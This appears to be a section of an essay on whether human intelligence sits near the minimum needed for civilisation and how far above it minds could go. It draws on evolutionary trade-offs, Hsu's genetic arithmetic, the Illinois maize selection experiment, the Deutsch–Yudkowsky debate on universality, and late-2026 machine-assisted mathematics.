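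Another reason is that people want things that selection does not reward, such as contraception. Someone might value mathematical talent for its own sake, even if it led to fewer children. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that one should still be able to explain how such an enhancement would reduce the number of descendants. If nobody can, it may have a serious unnoticed side effect.

The remaining explanation is that evolution could not produce the change. No animal can grow silicon chips, and some improvements can be reached only through intermediate forms that are less fit. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix, which often became fatally infected before modern surgery. A smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may be unable to remove it by gradually shrinking it. Evolution may also have had too little time, because variants with small advantages spread slowly.

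Evolution's lack of time matters most for the claim that humans are near the minimum of general intelligence. If human ability was still rising when civilisation began, some variants that raised it were still spreading. A treatment with the same effect as one of those variants would have no hidden disadvantage, and so would be an exception to Algernon's law.

### Whether intelligence helps a species to survive

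All these disadvantages affect how many offspring an individual leaves. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, the philosopher David Klotz (2026) argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence helps a whole species last, and he uses this to urge caution about building machines that have it.

Horseshoe crabs have very simple nervous systems and have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and about 76% of species died out, the survivors tended to be small animals that could eat many things and shelter underground or in water. Klotz found no study of mass extinctions in which intelligence helped species survive. He also cites 2016 research that found larger-brained mammals were at greater risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies, wean their young late and have small litters. Humans have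 invented nuclear weapons and may be able to engineer pandemics, and Klotz calls general intelligence perhaps the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets one species against a whole group of related species. The human lineage also goes back 450 million years, to early fish. Klotz picks out groups that lasted unusually long, although most groups without general intelligence died out. A fairer test would compare extinction rates among otherwise similar species, which is why the research on mammals is stronger evidence. But we can learn little from it about a species intelligent enough to store food for a bad decade or eventually deflect an asteroid.

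Klotz is right that a trait can help individuals while endangering their species. Larger brains are associated with lower death rates in birds, but with a higher risk of extinction in mammal species. Selection within a species will still raise average ability if cleverer people have more surviving children, even if their descendants will one day destroy themselves. The danger of extinction therefore does not lower a species' equilibrium level of intelligence. It could make clever species rare or short-lived, in which case most civilised species would have little time to evolve far beyond the level at which they started.

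### Near the minimum and near a ceiling at once

Human intelligence could be close to a biological ceiling in two senses. It may have reached equilibrium under the conditions in which humans evolved, or it may be near the most any brain made of neurons could achieve. The need for food and the risks of birth and childhood make an equilibrium quite plausible, but they are weak evidence about the physical maximum, because an equilibrium rises when food is plentiful or childhood becomes safer.

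A species whose intelligence is at equilibrium can also be near the minimum for civilisation. That minimum depends on how many people share what they know, so it can fall towards the species' level while ability stays the same. A ceiling close to the threshold therefore need not be the unlikely coincidence that people in the 2025 debate rejected.

Suppose a species has been at equilibrium for a very long time, with an ability of 100 on an arbitrary scale. While its bands are small and scattered, civilisation would require an ability of 115. As the population grows and the bands have more contact with each other, the requirement falls by one point every 1,000 years. After 15,000 years it reaches 100, and the species can begin to build a civilisation. If the first cities appear 3,000 years later, when the requirement is 97, their builders are three points above the minimum, even though the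 species' ability has stayed at its equilibrium of 100 throughout.

If the requirement instead fell abruptly, as it might when an ice age ends, the same species could end up far above the minimum. The last ice age ended abruptly in many places, while human population and knowledge had been growing slowly for much longer. People at equilibrium would therefore have been close to the minimum only if farming had depended mainly on that slow growth rather than on the climate.

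## How much higher than the human level intelligence can go

If humans are near the minimum intelligence needed for a technological civilisation, the maximum possible intelligence could be anywhere above them. Yudkowsky and Technically Exists argue that the maximum is above the human level because it would be a surprising coincidence if the minimum and maximum were the same.

This is reasonable, but it only makes a close match unlikely, and how unlikely depends on which limits seemed possible to begin with. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere up to 20 SDs above the threshold, the chance that it is within 2 SDs is 10%. If it is equally likely to be anywhere up to 4 SDs above, the chance is 50%. The appeal to coincidence doesn't help to choose between these ranges, so estimating the headroom requires other evidence. The appeal also fails if something links the two levels, for example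 if a civilisation requires a kind of understanding that no mind could surpass.

The question of how much higher intelligence can go needs separate answers for evolved brains and for minds in general. A brain has to grow inside a body, run on limited food, and send signals along slow nerve fibers, while a computer can fill a building and draw power from the grid.

### The range among living people

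Some people's brains are already better than the average human brain, which is the most direct evidence that better brains are possible. The standard example is John von Neumann, who made major contributions to mathematics, game theory and the design of computers. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) collects memories of von Neumann from his colleagues. The physicist Enrico Fermi told a former student that von Neumann thought faster than Fermi by as much as Fermi thought faster than the student. When Herman Goldstine, a computer pioneer, asked von Neumann how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, von Neumann recited the first chapter until Goldstine stopped him after 10 or 15 minutes.

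Hsu suggests that von Neumann might have been 6 standard deviations above average. That would be an IQ of 190, which about one person in a billion would reach if scores followed a bell curve that far. No test is reliable at that level, so the figure is only a guess.

Ability like von Neumann's doesn't seem to need an enormous head. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann's brain was apparently less than twice the average size, and that the correlation between brain size and IQ is only about 0.3. Some people already have brains 25% larger than average, so that increase cannot be enough by itself for superhuman intelligence.

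One exceptional person does not show that a whole species could be like him, since part of his ability probably came from upbringing and luck. With a heritability of 0.5, the expected genetic share of a 6 SD lead is 3 SDs, or 45 IQ points. That is still a lot compared with the first farmers' margin over the threshold for farming, which was plausibly between a few points and 20.

Extra ability seems to remain useful far above the average, at least in science. In a 1952 study described by Hsu, the psychologist Anne Roe gave difficult tests to 64 eminent scientists. Their median scores were around 4 standard deviations above the population average in both mathematics and verbal reasoning. Another study followed children who scored in roughly the top 1% at age 13. Those who scored in the top 0.01% were later much more likely to earn a patent or tenure at a research university than those in the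 lowest-scoring quarter of the group.

Test scores can also rise without any genetic change. In some cases, raw scores rose by the equivalent of 30 IQ points in about a century, a rise called the Flynn effect. Hsu attributes it largely to better schooling and living conditions, and compares it with the increase of nearly 2 standard deviations in European height. James Flynn thought that people had become better at particular skills, such as abstract reasoning, and that it was a mistake to ask whether intelligence as a whole had risen.

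### Adding up small genetic effects

Hsu argues that gene variants people already carry could produce someone far cleverer than von Neumann. Each child inherits a random mixture of helpful and harmful variants, so nobody has ever had nearly all of the helpful ones.

Suppose that N places in the genome affect ability, that each has a helpful and a harmful version, and that all the effects are equal and simply add up. Hsu's rough calculation is:

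one SD of ability ≈ √N extra helpful variants

gain from having all N ≈ N/√N = √N SDs

If 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, one standard deviation (SD) corresponds to about 100 extra helpful variants. Von Neumann would have had about 600 more helpful variants than the average person, and someone with all 10,000 would be about 100 SDs above the average.

This version ignores how common the variants are. Hsu also describes a case in which the harmful version at each place has a frequency of 10%, so the average person has 1,000 harmful variants. One SD is then about 32 variants, and someone with no harmful variants would be about 32 SDs above the average. If genes account for only half of the variation in ability, that corresponds to about 22 SDs of measured ability. The chance of a child having no harmful variants would be less than 1 in 10^457, so we would not expect anyone to have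 met such a person.

The figure of 10,000 is uncertain. Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people and estimated that a difference of one SD in ability corresponded to about 40 differences in DNA. That implies between 8,000 and 16,000 variants, depending on how rare the harmful versions are, but the noise in the comparison was probably larger than the signal. The possible gain grows only with the square root of the number of variants, so if there are 1,000 instead of 10,000, it falls from 32 SDs to 10, which would still be well beyond von Neumann.

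Natural selection would be very unlikely to produce such a person, because new harmful mutations keep appearing while it removes the old ones. Hsu's calculation is about what human genes could produce if someone chose the best combination.

### What selection did to maize

Farmers have bred some traits far beyond their original range. Hsu notes that wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while modern farm chickens lay almost one a day.

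The longest experiment of this kind began at the University of Illinois in 1896. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews more than a century of its results. C.G. Hopkins bred four strains from a single variety of maize, selecting for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernels. In each generation, the researchers analysed individual ears and grew the next from roughly the best fifth.

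| | Oil (grams per kg) | Protein (grams per kg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original average | 47 | 109 |
| High strain after about 100 generations | 224 | 269 |
| Rise, in SDs of the original population | about 43 | about 15 |

By generation 61, the strains' averages were beyond those of any unselected maize. The two low strains stopped changing after generation 76, perhaps because there was so little oil or protein left to lose. The high strains kept improving, and their genetic variation did not fall significantly between generations 69 and 98. The high-protein strain seems to have stopped responding to selection by generation 116, although its kernels still varied.

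A population's current range can therefore be a very poor guide to what its genes could produce. Someone who took the oiliest ear in the field in 1896 as the limit for maize would have underestimated that limit by dozens of standard deviations.

However, as the oil in the high-oil strain rose from 161 to 224 grams per kilogram, starch fell from 435 to 336. This trade-off might have ruined a wild plant, but it did not stop the experiment because researchers looked after the plants. Extra resources also helped, as the gain in protein per generation rose from 1.4 to 2.6 grams per kilogram after the researchers began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53.

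Selection was also much stronger than it usually is in nature. The best fifth of a population averages about 1.4 SDs above the mean. In the earlier example, where each extra SD of ability brought 2% more surviving children, parents averaged only 0.02 SDs above the mean. The experiment is good evidence that the variation in a population can support enormous changes, but it doesn't show that natural selection would ever make them.

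### Whether the effects keep adding up

Hsu's calculation also assumes that each helpful variant adds as much to an extraordinary brain as to an ordinary one. The effects look roughly additive among living people. The correlation between IQ scores is 0.82 for identical twins raised together, 0.47 for ordinary siblings, who share about half as much of their genetic variation, and 0.05 for unrelated adoptive siblings.

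But Hsu also explains why effects would look additive even if variants interacted strongly. When harmful variants are rare, few people carry both variants in any given interacting pair, so most differences between people come from variants acting separately. This weakens the case for adding up the measured effects to predict the intelligence of someone with no harmful variants, because researchers measure each effect in people who carry about a thousand of them, and it might be quite different in someone with none.

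Suppose that each additional set of 32 helpful variants adds 10% less ability than the set before. The first three sets then add 2.7 SDs instead of 3, a difference researchers could easily miss, especially because IQ tests are designed to make scores fit a bell curve. All 32 sets together add less than 10 SDs.

Interactions between genes can also help selection. A variant with no effect in one genetic background can have a large effect in another, so selection may uncover new variation as it changes the background. This could partly explain why the Illinois maize improved for so long. When the researchers crossed high-oil with low-oil maize, the offspring had less oil than the average of the two parent strains, which Dudley takes as a sign of interactions.

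Long-range predictions of the response to selection were unreliable even for maize. *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize* (Leng, 1961) checked 12 predictions made by extending earlier trends, and at least nine were seriously wrong. Intelligence should be harder to predict than oil content because it depends on many parts of the brain working together.

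Hsu's more modest main conclusion is that some possible combination of existing variants would put a person as far above von Neumann as he was above an ordinary person. That would be about 12 SDs above average, which is plausible but not certain, since the example with shrinking effects falls short of it. A gain of 100 SDs would correspond to an IQ of 1,600, and nobody knows what such a score would mean.

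### Whether understanding is all or nothing

The physicist David Deutsch thinks no mind can surpass a human one in the range of programs it could run, given enough time and memory. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he says that brains are Turing-complete, which means they can carry out any calculation that any other computer can if speed and memory don't limit them. He adds that if someone built a machine that thought faster than a brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

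Deutsch applies the same reasoning to concepts. Suppose an alien can understand something only because of a special structure in its brain. That structure must be a kind of computer, so engineers could build a device that did the same job and connect it to a human brain. He concludes that humans and any machines with general intelligence can understand the same range of concepts.

Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) includes a "General Intelligence Theorem". As Yudkowsky describes it, a mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so Egan's future has human-level minds running on fast computers but no superintelligences. Egan has defended a similar view outside fiction. He compared minds with his 1988 home computer, which could do almost anything his 2008 one could if he was patient enough to keep swapping floppy disks.

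If this is right, it could supply the link that the coincidence argument overlooks. A species might need universal understanding to build a civilisation, and no mind could have more than that. Every civilised species would then be at both the minimum needed for civilisation and the maximum possible, at least in what it could understand.

#### Differences between people

Patel objects that people differ greatly in what they can do. In one survey, between 21% and 24% of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and Patel doubts that they could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, except in people with brain damage, the difference is in "software", meaning the ideas and interests people have acquired. He compares the adults in the survey to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

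Patel then points to identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that parents might unconsciously respond to some unknown feature of a child's appearance, which identical twins would share. That is possible, but he has no evidence for such a feature, and it would have to influence many different families in nearly the same way. Inherited differences in how well brains work are a simpler explanation.

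Deutsch also thinks an ape could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If so, Turing-completeness explains very little about why humans build cities and apes do not.

#### Simulating a mind by hand

Yudkowsky's reply distinguishes carrying out a calculation from understanding it. He imagines someone who cannot learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, but who is immortal, never gets bored and has an endless paper tape. By following simple rules, this person could simulate a computer that was simulating von Neumann. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person still would not. He adds that an immortal mouse would also count as universal in this sense.

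The simulation would be slow, too. Yudkowsky says a human brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each carried one signal a second, and the person with the tape could work out one signal a second, simulating one second of von Neumann's thinking would take about three million years.

Deutsch could answer that people would add devices to their brains instead of using paper, and would then really understand. That may be true, but a person with such additions would have a more capable mind than any human alive today. His argument therefore leaves room for intelligence above the current human level, though people could reach it too. The argument is about what a mind can ever understand, whereas general intelligence also depends on how quickly and reliably the mind comes to understand it.

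Yudkowsky thinks that humans are also far from fully general. A mind that could rewrite its own program might give itself a suitable way of representing any new problem, which people can't do. He concedes that every future technology people have imagined seems to be within human powers of abstraction. This is weak evidence that those powers are sufficient, because people could hardly imagine a technology that required greater ones.

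### Whether the human level is a special point

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh rejects the idea that the human level of intelligence is special. He describes human intelligence as one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, or more accurately as a spread of points, since people differ. He compares the belief that the human level is special to the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

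Walsh argues against the prediction that machines will improve themselves explosively once they reach the human level, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. A machine that starts at 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, can improve forever without ever passing 200. In 2016 Walsh still expected machines to surpass the human level within 30 or 40 years.

Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit, and little reason to think the limit must be far beyond it. That is about as much as the coincidence argument can establish by itself. He also points out that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no computer program can solve every case of them, however powerful the machine, so more intelligence would not remove that limit.

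### What machines had shown by late 2026

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it.

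The release also included a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions, called Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that separate checks of both results found no errors.

Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so a mathematician working with a machine can do things that people had not managed alone. This shows that minds can achieve more than unaided people have, at least in mathematics, but it does not show how much more.

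It is less clear whether the proof is beyond human understanding. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading all 17 million lines would take about 16 years. But a version of about 76,000 lines appeared within five days, and reading that at the same pace would take less than a month. Even then, a reader could accept every step without seeing why the proof works, like someone following the rules on Yudkowsky's paper tape.

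Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from AI models. Two days after the proof was released, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 statements it did not prove. Deutsch would expect people to understand the whole proof eventually, and the gaps in a draft written in two days are no evidence against that.

The same generation of machines made mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test by Kelly and colleagues, has 544 such questions, based on ones that at least one AI model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every slightly different version of a question. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with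 these than with text.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against a single scale of intelligence because machines combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within one subject. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments. On this view, a machine can be far above people in one respect and below them in another, with no correct way to average the two. It would be clearly more intelligent than people only if it did at least as well at everything and better at some things. The models in Kelly and colleagues' test did not meet that standard, but they made mistakes on tasks that people can do, so those mistakes are not evidence of a limit on possible minds.

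The machines are also weak evidence of how far evolution could have taken brains, because engineers don't face evolution's limits, such as an animal's food supply. Humans could have built the same machines whether their intelligence had stopped rising long before farming began or would have kept rising for another million years.
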